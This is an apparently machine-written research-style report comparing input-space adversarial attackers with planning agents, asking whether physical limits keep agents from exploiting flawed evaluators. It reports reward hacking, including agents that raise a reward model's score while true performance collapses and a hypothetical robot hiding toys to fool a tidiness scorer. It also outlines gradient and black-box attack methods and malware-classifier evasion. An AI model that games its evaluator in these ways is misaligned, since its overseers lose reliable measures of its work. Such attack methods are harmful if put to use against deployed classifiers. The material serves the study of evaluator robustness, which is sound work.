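# Physical realizability limits on planners compared with input-space attackers

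## Evaluators, planners and attackers who set the input directly

Many machine-learning systems contain an evaluator, a component that scores another component's output. An evaluator might grade a chatbot's answer, a camera image of a room that a robot has just tidied, or a position in a board game. A person or an animal that judges by looking also counts as an evaluator. Evaluators make mistakes, and some inputs, called fooling inputs, get a high score even though what they represent is bad by the standard the evaluator's makers intended.

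Researchers have mostly studied fooling inputs by acting as input-space attackers, who can set the evaluator's input to any value, for example by choosing every pixel of an image. Such attackers nearly always succeed. A robot instead affects the input by changing the world that the evaluator's camera records. An input is physically realizable for an agent if the agent can produce a state of the world that would cause it. A great many of the images an attacker could enter are not realizable for any agent. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives, which matters because people train agents against evaluators they know to be imperfect.

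### Learned evaluators

Some evaluators are rules that a programmer wrote. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three kinds of scorer for training language models: rule-based rewards, which check, for example, that a mathematical answer is correct and correctly formatted; language models that act as judges; and reward models, which are networks trained on human or machine judgments. Rules are hard to write where many answers are acceptable, as with proofs, and harder still for tact or good prose, so engineers use reward models for these tasks.

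To train one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask annotators which of the two is better. They then adjust the network until its scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

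Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A response that leads by one point should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points about 95%. The annotators' choices therefore directly constrain only the scores of responses resembling those in the pairs. The trained network still returns a score for any text, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this score is a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is.

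An evaluator's score may track something simpler than quality. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers rewarded a language model only for the length of its responses and got performance comparable to that from a learned reward model. Good results on familiar data do not rule this out. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews studies in which reward models predicted preferences accurately on data like their training data but still had exploitable blind spots. Combining several reward models helped but did not eliminate the blind spots.

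### Agents that pursue the score

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that, at each timestep, takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from all its past actions and observations. A reward model scores the agent's behaviour, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For language models, developers first train the model on human-annotated responses, then train the reward model and run reinforcement learning against its score.

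An agent can also use the evaluator's score when choosing its actions. For this it needs a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to. The agent tries out many sequences of actions in the world model, gets the evaluator's score for each predicted result, and carries out the highest-scoring sequence. Leike and colleagues note that the reward model then has to be accurate about actions the agent never takes.

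Here, a planner is an agent that chooses actions by their expected score and affects the evaluator's input only through those actions. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring actions, but more slowly and over many attempts, so experiments on trained agents bear on planners as well. The evaluator's errors matter both in training and in use. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes language models exploiting their evaluators at both stages. In use, the score may come from a user's stated objective or from another model's feedback.

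### Adversarial examples

Research on attackers who write the input directly grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in 2013. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of photographs, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples.

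The damage done by changing an input depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to a person, but the network still got 51% of them right.

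The attacker gets the direction from the gradient, which lists how fast a calculation's output changes as each of its inputs changes. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its parameters, the network's internal numbers, to adjust them so that the error falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels so that the error rises. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer-security researcher concluded from this that anyone who can train a model can attack it. Ordinary software has no comparable method, so people have to find its bugs one by one.

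Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step. The attacker computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

No pixel changes by more than ε, a limit that most later work adopted in some form. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet classified correctly with 57.7% confidence. After a shift with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, the picture looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how an attacker who wants a particular wrong label takes the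 step that lowers the error for that label. An attacker who wants a high score from a reward model would similarly step in the direction that raises the score.

The small-change bound guarantees that the picture still shows what it showed before, so the new label is indisputably wrong. But an input can fool a network without meeting this bound. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. In 98.35% of cases the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. An agent that only seeks a high score has no reason to stay near any natural image, so the bound does not apply to it.

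### A worked linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues explained their results by the way many small terms add up. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. With three colour values per pixel, the image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The evaluator multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get its score.

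Now an attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 1/255 (ignoring values already at the end of their range). Each shift adds 0.01/255 to the score, and there are 150,528 of them:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If a logistic function σ turns the score into a probability, a rise of 5.9 can raise that probability from 5% to 95%. Yet the new image is still very close to the old one, at a straight-line distance of about 1.5. The typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples.

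Compare someone who shifts every value by the same 1/255 but picks the signs by tossing a coin. Most of the gains and losses cancel. What typically remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The informed attack raises the score about 388 times as much as choosing directions by coin toss, with shifts of the same size, only because it coordinates their directions. To raise the score by one point, the attacker must move 25,500 values in the right direction and leave the others alone. Partial coordination also helps. An attacker who gets 51% of the signs right can expect a rise of about 0.12, roughly eight times what coin-tossing typically yields. But to get a large effect from invisible changes, the attacker must match tens of thousands of shifts to their individual weights.

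Real networks are not linear, and the linear explanation has not held up well for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This gives defenders little reassurance, since the one-step attack works whatever the explanation is. The linear example is best read as an illustration of how small changes can accumulate.

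### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the example knew all the evaluator's weights and could therefore compute its gradients. Security researchers call this white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the resulting scores or labels.

An attacker with only black-box access can still fool a classifier. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that companies hosted online, using only the labels these returned. They began with a small set of images, for instance ten of each handwritten digit, and asked the target classifier to label them. They trained a substitute network on these labels. They then made new images by shifting the old ones in directions where the substitute's output varied most, submitted those for labelling, and retrained, repeating the cycle several times.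 Once the substitute imitated the target well enough, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and sent the resulting images to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

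The method works because an input that fools one network often fools another that different people trained on different data. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues had already seen it between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, though the effect was considerably weaker there. Transfer also defeats the obvious defence of hiding the gradient, for example by returning only the most likely label without probabilities. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that the same inputs still fool the network when its gradient is hidden, and that an attacker can use a substitute network to make good guesses at what they are.

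Other defences have also had limited success. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* counts more than nine thousand papers in ten years, but reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, levelled off in the four years after 2020. It also suggests that the field might have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has the whole model and can alter any pixel.

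Having information about a model is separate from being able to set its input. A black-box attacker has less information about the model than a white-box attacker, but both set the input directly. A planner that can run its evaluator inside its own search may have complete information about it and still be unable to set a single pixel of its input directly.

### The worry about planners

A planner searches for high scores without distinguishing deserved ones from undeserved ones. If the evaluator has the kind of errors that attackers find, a strong enough search may find them too, without any intention to deceive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised this worry early, describing a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function".

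Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari video games, in which a new agent was trained from scratch against a fully trained, frozen reward model. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual score in the game collapsed. Newer systems have this problem too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that language models trained for counselling and creative writing still exploit their reward models, and that retraining the reward models on the discovered exploits did not prevent this.

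*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a theoretical result in the same direction. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can improve the score on one while worsening the score on the other. Apart from trivial cases, no such pair exists when the agent can adopt any policy. The result concerns policies, so it applies even to agents that can only act. However, it shows only that some change of policy would raise one score and lower the other. It doesn't establish how much harm that change would do or whether a search for high scores would lead to it. The paper recommends limiting the available policies or the strength of the optimization.

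The Atari agent found errors it could trigger with its joystick, which is much weaker than finding the errors an attacker can trigger by choosing 150,528 signs one at a time. A robot that turns up a lamp brightens nearly the whole picture. In the linear example, with positive and negative weights scattered at random, the effect of such a change would mostly cancel. Leike and colleagues noted that, unlike the attackers in most of the literature, an agent would have to produce its adversarial inputs through its environment. A planner may therefore be unable to reach the evaluator's errors, even though they exist.

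## What an agent can reach: stating the difference exactly

A household robot has ten minutes to tidy a living room. A wall camera then takes one picture, and a network trained on people's judgments scores it for tidiness from 0 to 1. An input-space attacker would edit the picture directly. The robot can change the picture only by moving things in the room, and how hard it is to change the picture this way depends on the room, the camera and the robot's arm.

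### States, actions and inputs

A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment: where each toy lies, how the light falls, how the robot's joints are bent, and also what condition the camera is in. At each step the agent picks an action a from its action space, and the dynamics T determine the next state:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

The action space can change with the state, as *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) allows in its account of reinforcement learning. For example, a robot can't drop a toy it isn't holding. After H steps (the horizon), the observation function O turns the final state s into the evaluator's input, x = O(s). The evaluator R then scores x. The intended value V, which the evaluator's makers wanted to measure, depends on the state of the room, regardless of how the picture looks.

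The attacker and the planner then solve different problems:

attacker: choose any input x to maximise R(x)

planner: choose actions a(0), …, a(H−1) to maximise R(O(s(H)))

The planner is in effect maximising R over its reachable set, the inputs that some sequence of its actions can cause. This is a subset of all inputs, so the planner's best score cannot exceed the attacker's. The two scores can be equal, and the definitions don't determine how large any gap is. If chance affects the dynamics, the planner maximises its expected score, and an input it could produce only by luck adds little to that expected score. If the evaluator scores every step, the planner maximises the sum of the scores, usually with less weight on later ones.

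O protects the evaluator because some inputs correspond to no state, but it also exposes the evaluator because some inputs correspond to several. A room with toys in their box and a room with toys pushed under the sofa can produce the same picture, although V is high for the first and low for the second. No improvement to the network can distinguish the two rooms, because its input is the same for both.

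### Four conditions for exploiting an evaluator

A planner can exploit its evaluator only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail on its own: an input that fools the evaluator exists, the planner can reach it, the planner's search finds it, and reaching it scores higher than the honest route after subtracting the effort each takes. The honest route is the best-scoring way of doing what the evaluator was meant to reward, which here is putting the toys away.

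Suppose first that the room has no hiding places and the network scores every possible picture correctly. The robot then has no error to exploit, even with an excellent arm and unlimited computing power.

Suppose the network gives 0.99 to a certain pattern of coloured speckle. An attacker with the network's gradients could compute this fooling input in seconds. The robot may even know the pattern, but it cannot use it if no arrangement of toys, cushions and lamps makes the camera record that pattern.

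A robot can fail to find an error that is within its reach. Suppose a blanket thrown over the toys with one particular fold also scores 0.99, and the robot could do this in a minute. An arm with seven motors, each of which can turn forward, turn back or hold still at each of 100 steps, has 3^700 possible action sequences, or about 10^334. Any search covers only a tiny fraction of these, so what the robot finds depends on what guides the search. Its world model might also wrongly predict that the blanket will fall flat, in which case the robot will reject the sequence that produces the fold even if the search considers it.

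Finally, the robot may find the blanket trick and reject it. Suppose the planner subtracts a penalty for time and battery use from each score. The trick scores 0.99 with a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.94. Honest tidying scores 0.97 with a penalty of 0.02, which leaves 0.95, so the robot tidies. But if the network underrates this family's patterned carpet and gives the honestly tidied room only 0.90, the trick comes out 0.06 ahead and the robot uses it. An evaluator can therefore cause cheating by underrating good work as well as by overrating bad work.

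When a delicate exploit takes too much effort, an agent's best option may be a crude exploit rather than honest work. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Researchers had designed markings that make a network misread the sign, but these take effort and expertise. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works from every angle and in any light. Similarly, the tidying robot could shove everything behind the sofa.

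### Three kinds of limit

The second condition, reachability, can fail for three different reasons.

A physical limit applies when no state of the world could cause the input. For example, a lens spreads each point of light over neighbouring pixels, so no scene produces an image with a single white pixel surrounded by pure black ones.

A causal limit applies when some state of the world would produce the input, but no actions can reach that state in time. For example, the network might give a very high score to a sofa covered in a particular check. Such a sofa could exist, but no agent could reupholster one in ten minutes.

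An actuator limit applies when the actions exist but the agent's body can't perform them. For example, a person could straighten the picture above the fireplace, but the robot can't because its arm is too short.

A longer horizon loosens the causal limit, and a better arm or a stepladder loosens the actuator limit. The physical limit holds for every agent, but what it rules out depends on what O includes. The camera's condition is part of the state, so a robot that can hold a printed photograph in front of the lens can produce many inputs that no arrangement of furniture could.

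Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, tested the physical limit in simulation. They placed a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a 3D scene, in front of an image classifier. In the terms used here, the scene is the state, the renderer is O and the classifier is R. They first altered pixels to fool the classifier, then searched for surface shapes, materials and lighting that would reproduce the altered picture. The mismatch between the rendered picture and the altered one didn't shrink, so either no such scene exists or their optimizer couldn't find one.

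They also attacked the scene directly, while limiting how much the rendered image could change. Against the network ResNet-34, pixel attacks succeeded 99.57% of the time. Changing the lighting succeeded 14.16% of the time and changing the material 3.43%. Tilting the object's surface succeeded 88.41% of the time, and all three changes together 94.85%, though the visible change was then about three times as large as in the pixel attack. The high figures probably overstate what a household robot could achieve, because the surface attack could tilt each point of the surface separately, which a robot can't do. Since a planner has no reason to limit visible change, the low figures may understate what it could achieve. According to the survey *RenderBender* (2024), researchers have done little further work on lighting because they lack tools that control light realistically across a whole scene.

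### Malware that must still run

Computer-security researchers encountered the same problem with malware. A malware classifier usually receives a list of numbers computed from a program, called features, which record facts such as whether the program asks for a certain permission. In a feature-space attack, the attacker changes this list directly, whereas in a problem-space attack the attacker changes the program, which must still run and do its damage.

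*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how the two are related. Its feature mapping, from programs to lists, plays the role of O. The mapping generally has no inverse, because some lists match no program and others match many. For software it is also not differentiable, so an attacker can use a gradient to find which features to change but not how to rewrite the program.

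They list four constraints on a problem-space attack: the attacker has only certain transformations available, and the altered object must keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. The first constraint corresponds to a planner's action space. Preprocessing corresponds to whatever the camera does to the picture before the network receives it, which O already covers. The requirements to keep function and look plausible constrain a malware author much more than a planner. The author's program must still do its harm after it is altered, but a robot that only needs a high score may ruin the carpet to get it, unless someone is watching or the evaluator penalises the damage.

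The attacker's changes also have side effects. Adding one harmless-looking feature to a program can require adding all the code that feature needs, and the extra code changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that these side effects follow no particular gradient direction and may raise or lower the score. Similarly, when a robot moves a toy to a shelf, the toy casts a shadow on the wall, and moving it may uncover a stain.

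Two of their theorems give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a problem-space attack to exist. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that carry over to features. This becomes sufficient if the attacker also has a valid transformation for every permitted change of features. Someone who edits image files meets this second requirement, since each pixel can change independently. A robot in front of a camera is far from meeting it. But the requirement is much stronger than a planner needs, because a single fooling input inside the reachable set is enough.

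In malware detection, the constraints gave little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, only adding code so that the malicious function survived. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they automatically produced thousands of apps that evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

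Kozák and colleagues came closer to the planner this report considers by training a reinforcement-learning agent whose only actions were changes that keep a Windows program working. The agent evaded the classifier it had trained against a little over half the time, but seldom evaded commercial antivirus products. Applying the same changes at random worked better against those products than the agent did. The agent had learned one evaluator's errors, which poorly predicted the errors of others.

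The constraints did make searching slower. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that, across three domains, attacks producing realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as those that ignored realism. The ratio was smallest for text, where the realistic attacks swap words for synonyms, and largest for malware, where the time rose from 0.002 to 45.3 seconds per example. Even a 45-second search won't deter an attacker who needs a single success, but the delay matters more to an agent that must search again at every step. A physical robot also can't try out thousands of rooms a minute unless it has a good world model.

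Programs may be an unusually easy case, however. An attacker can add a great deal to a program without affecting what it does, and so can vary many features freely. How far malware results carry over to a robot depends on whether it can change as much in its surroundings without affecting its task.

### What the rules allow an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences had mostly assumed an attacker who matches no real threat. They sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker may change a given example only in ways that no person could detect. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system where an attacker would face this restriction. The next attacker may make visible changes but must preserve the content, like someone who streams a boxing match illegally and crops the video to evade a copyright filter. A third may submit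 anything that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguised face that must get past both a camera and a guard. Spammers and malware authors may submit anything that carries their message or code. The last kind of attacker has no restrictions, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues treat the need to carry out an attack physically as a separate matter. The phone thief may present any face, but has to make it from physical materials. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, similarly distinguish attackers who feed numbers directly to a network from those who must place objects where a camera will record them. The paper also restricts which areas of the image the attacker can affect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an adversary confined to the physical world may still know the model's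 internals.

Under this scheme, a planner can submit any input it can physically produce, whatever the size of the change. The standard pixel attacker can alter an image in any way, physically possible or not, but only by a tiny amount. Each can therefore produce inputs that the other cannot. A planner never scores higher than an input-space attacker whose changes can be any size, but it can score higher than the attackers in most published experiments, who must stay within a small distance ε of a given photograph. For example, a robot that turns a sofa upside down may fool an evaluator that withstands every change within ε.

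An attacker and a planner also have different goals, even though Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it). An attacker fails if the input turns out to deserve its score, whereas a planner loses nothing and will take the honest route whenever that scores highest.

### Seven motors and 150,528 values

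We can use the linear example from the previous section to estimate roughly how much an actuator limit reduces the possible increase in the score. The attacker in that example raised the score by 5.9 with a change of Euclidean length 1.52.

Now give the job to an arm with seven motors. Assume that each motor moves the picture along one fixed direction in the space of 150,528 values, that these directions are random, and that the robot can combine them in any proportion. For a linear evaluator, the gain from a change is its length multiplied by the part of the weight vector that points the same way. The attacker uses the whole vector. Its squared length divides evenly, on average, among 150,528 perpendicular directions, so seven random ones capture 7/150,528 of it. The gain shrinks by the square root of that fraction:

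√(7/150,528) ≈ 0.0068, or about 0.7%

The best change of length 1.52 now raises the score by only about 0.04. With so few directions, the result varies from draw to draw. In nine draws out of ten, the robot gets between about 0.4% and 1.0% of the attacker's gain.

If the arm acts for 100 steps and each step contributes seven new directions, the robot has 700:

√(700/150,528) ≈ 0.068, or about 7%

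That gives a gain of about 0.40. The gain grows with the square root of the number of directions, so a hundred times as many directions yield only ten times the gain, while 1% of the directions still keeps 10% of it.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves the general result that if an attacker of a linear classifier must stay within m random directions out of d, the smallest change that flips the label grows by a factor of about √(d/m). This factor is nearly exact once m reaches about 250 but much looser for small m. The proof extends to classifiers with curved boundaries only if the curvature is slight compared with m/d. For seven directions out of 150,528, the boundary's radius of curvature must be several hundred thousand times the distance from the input to the boundary. Real networks are unlikely to have boundaries that flat, so the 0.7% figure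 is only an illustration and the proof does not guarantee it.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, checked the pattern on a real ImageNet network with 150,528 input values. They confined attacks to random subsets of m of the d values and measured how often they worked. When they limited the straight-line length of the change, success depended on that limit multiplied by √(m/d), as the linear model predicts. When they limited the change to each value separately, success depended on the limit multiplied by m/d. Success dropped significantly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the values.

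The missing square root makes a large difference to an agent that controls only a few pixels. In the linear example, an agent that controls seven values and shifts each by 1/255 gains about 0.0003. Even moving all seven across their full range would gain at most 0.07. Motors gain more because each one changes thousands of values at once.

### Large changes and what the linear model leaves out

All these fractions compare changes of equal size, but nothing restricts a planner to small changes. A planner with seven directions recovers the full gain of 5.9 if its change is about 147 times (1/0.0068) as large as the attacker's.

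In theory, the planner could remove the whole handicap by making a change 147 times as large as the attacker's. That would be a distance of about 223 (147 times 1.52), while two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The average pixel value would have to shift by more than half its range, and many would reach pure black or full brightness first, so the actual gain would be smaller. With 700 directions, the planner needs a change only 15 times as large as the attacker's, which is a distance of about 22, or a typical shift of 6% of the range per value. A person would notice the change but could still recognize the scene as a room.

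The robot probably doesn't have 700 directions. The camera takes one picture at the end, when seven joint angles describe the arm's pose, however many steps it took. Earlier steps affect the picture only through the lasting changes they made to the scene. Twenty loose toys, each with three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, would add 120 dimensions. An evaluator that scores a video of all 100 steps would register every movement, but it would also have 100 times as many input values, which brings the fraction back to 0.7%.

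The assumption of random directions is weaker still. Godfrey and colleagues note that attackers can do better by choosing their directions carefully. A robot doesn't choose how its motors change a picture, but the changes are far from random, because the robot moves objects and its evaluator was trained on pictures in which objects had moved. The arm may therefore have much more influence on the score than 0.7% suggests. Much of that influence will be legitimate, since putting toys in a box should raise a tidiness score. The linear model doesn't include V, so we can't use it to separate legitimate gains from illegitimate ones.

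It also misses what happens when large changes move inputs far from a network's training data. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a case with even fewer dimensions than the seven-motor arm. They took detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, and changed only the six numbers that set each object's position and orientation. The changes could be any size as long as the object's centre stayed in view. They rendered the results and gave them to Inception-v3, an image classifier of the time. For the median object, the network correctly classified only 3.09% of randomly chosen poses. Across all 30 objects, it assigned 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

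Some of these errors are easy to excuse, such as when the object is tiny in the distance or fills the frame. The network was also usually less confident when wrong than when right, and newer classifiers may do better. Yet the median object received 240 different wrong labels, even counting only those with a confidence of at least 70%. Most labels are still out of reach for any single object, so someone who wanted a particular label might not get it from the object they had. But Alcorn and colleagues found all of these errors by trying random poses, without using a gradient.

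## The argument that physical limits protect an evaluator

Someone who has seen how attackers compute adversarial examples may reasonably doubt that a tidying robot would ever produce one. The doubt amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The known fooling inputs are finely tuned and almost never occur by themselves.
2. An agent that acts in the world can only bring about inputs that physical processes generate.
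3. Those processes, which include sensor noise and changes of viewpoint, destroy fine tuning.

If all three hold, a planner will rarely meet a fooling input, however many its evaluator has.

In this form the argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have mostly stated its parts in passing, and two of the clearest statements come from papers that go on to undermine it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe the usual pixel changes as "quite contrived and hence unlikely to exist in the real world", so one might suspect they matter only when someone is attacking. Alcorn and colleagues write that, among all the possible combinations of lighting, traffic and weather, the chance of a camera ever meeting such exactly arranged pixels is "infinitesimal". For the claim that pixel attacks may not carry over to the real world, they cite, among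 others, a 2017 paper by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. These remarks concern image classifiers and self-driving cars, and the reconstruction extends them to planners.

The argument is strongest as a claim about expected scores, which allows for some fooling inputs being within reach. Suppose the robot could arrange some cushions so that the picture scores 0.99 if they land to the millimetre and 0.30 otherwise, and that it manages this precision one time in twenty. The trick's expected score is about 0.33, far below the 0.95 that honest tidying earned in the earlier example, so the robot would reject the trick even if it knew about it.

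### Choosing from a feasible region

In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John_Maxwell (2019) applies similar reasoning to agents that optimize. The post starts from the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that research on adversarial examples had mostly studied toy games. John_Maxwell argues that when an agent optimizes a flawed score, no adversary is trying to select an input that the evaluator handles badly, and the agent picks the available option that it expects to score highest.

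The post calls these options the feasible region, which corresponds roughly to the reachable set. It proposes a contest to measure how well programs choose from such a region. A program receives labelled data from an unknown function, then a region that may contain little or no labelled data, and must name the best input there. It is judged by how far that input's true value falls short of the best available. In a harder version, most inputs have negative value, and the program may abstain for a score of zero.

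The classic adversarial example is an unusual case of this contest, in which the region contains only two points and an adversary has picked both after inspecting the program's model. John_Maxwell thinks the universe is "rarely perverse enough" to offer such a choice, and even suspects that a broader action space makes the problem easier.

The argument is right that physical settings, such as a living room, aren't arranged to exploit a network's weaknesses. But the planner chooses among its options by the evaluator's score, which favors overrated ones. The rarity of fooling inputs protects the evaluator less as the planner compares more options. Suppose that one reachable input in ten million is a fooling input that outscores every legitimate option. A planner that compares two random options will encounter one about once in five million decisions, while a planner that compares ten million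 will encounter at least one in 63% of its decisions.

Gilmer and colleagues make a related point about who moves first. If an attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An evaluator that stays fixed while a planner searches against it has moved first, which favours the attacker. The post concedes part of this, granting that classification errors remain and that optimization as well as adversaries may push inputs away from the region where a model performs well.

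### Rare errors close to ordinary inputs

The post also gives a reason to doubt that fooling inputs are a special kind of input. Suppose one classifier is 99% accurate and another, with unrelated errors, is 99.9% accurate. When they disagree, the better one is right about ten times out of eleven, so anyone who has the better one can use it to find inputs that fool the worse one. A commenter objected that not all such inputs are adversarial examples. A cat detector might mistake a close-up of the sun for a cat, but that picture is far from any likely starting image. John_Maxwell replied with a broader definition that suits planners better, under which any input that someone deliberately finds to cause an error counts.

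Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied how ordinary and adversarial errors are related on an artificial task with unambiguous right answers. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a randomly drawn point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by following the gradient while keeping each point on its own sphere, so the random draw could also have produced every input they visited. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

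They also proved that on this task any classifier that makes some errors has one fairly near most points, whatever its design. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where p is the accuracy on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. The reason is geometric. Errors keep farthest from everything else if they gather in a cap around one pole, but nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface must extend almost that far.

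A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can have near-perfect accuracy and still make errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if every axis ends between the two spheres. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, yet most of its axes were wrong (325 by one count in the paper, 394 by another). The effects of the wrong axes cancelled out on nearly every random point. Training that started from a perfect solution lowered the average loss but brought the errors back.

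These errors were all ordinary points, so fooling inputs need not be unnatural. But the experiment supports the claim that they almost never occur by themselves. It also supports the argument from actuator limits, because the first network's boundary was close to ideal on a two-dimensional slice in random directions, and the large errors appeared only on slices that included a direction the attack had found. A planner that could move the input in only a few random directions would probably find almost no errors in this evaluator.

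The proof is about spheres and doesn't carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Real data therefore seems to leave room for much more robust classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when the data are spread out enough, and another that they are avoidable when each class is sufficiently localized. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a method that produces a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, including under attack.

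### The dispute over squiggles

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors altogether. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but weren't in it, and on which the function departs from what people intended. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them by itself. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. Given enough of both, he expected training on adversarial examples to work.

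The 2024 essay leans towards Christiano's view. It relies mainly on an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained classifiers to resist small changes to an image and then attacked them with larger ones. The changes that fooled these classifiers also altered what people reported seeing, whereas random changes of the same size did not. If that holds widely, the errors that remain after such training are closer to illusions that people share than to squiggles.

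A commenter on the essay pointed out that training against attacks requires a list of what the attacker may do, but an agent that optimizes the world might do anything. The usual method also assumes that an image close to a labelled one has the same label. This gives no guidance about inputs far from every labelled one, and a planner can produce many such inputs.

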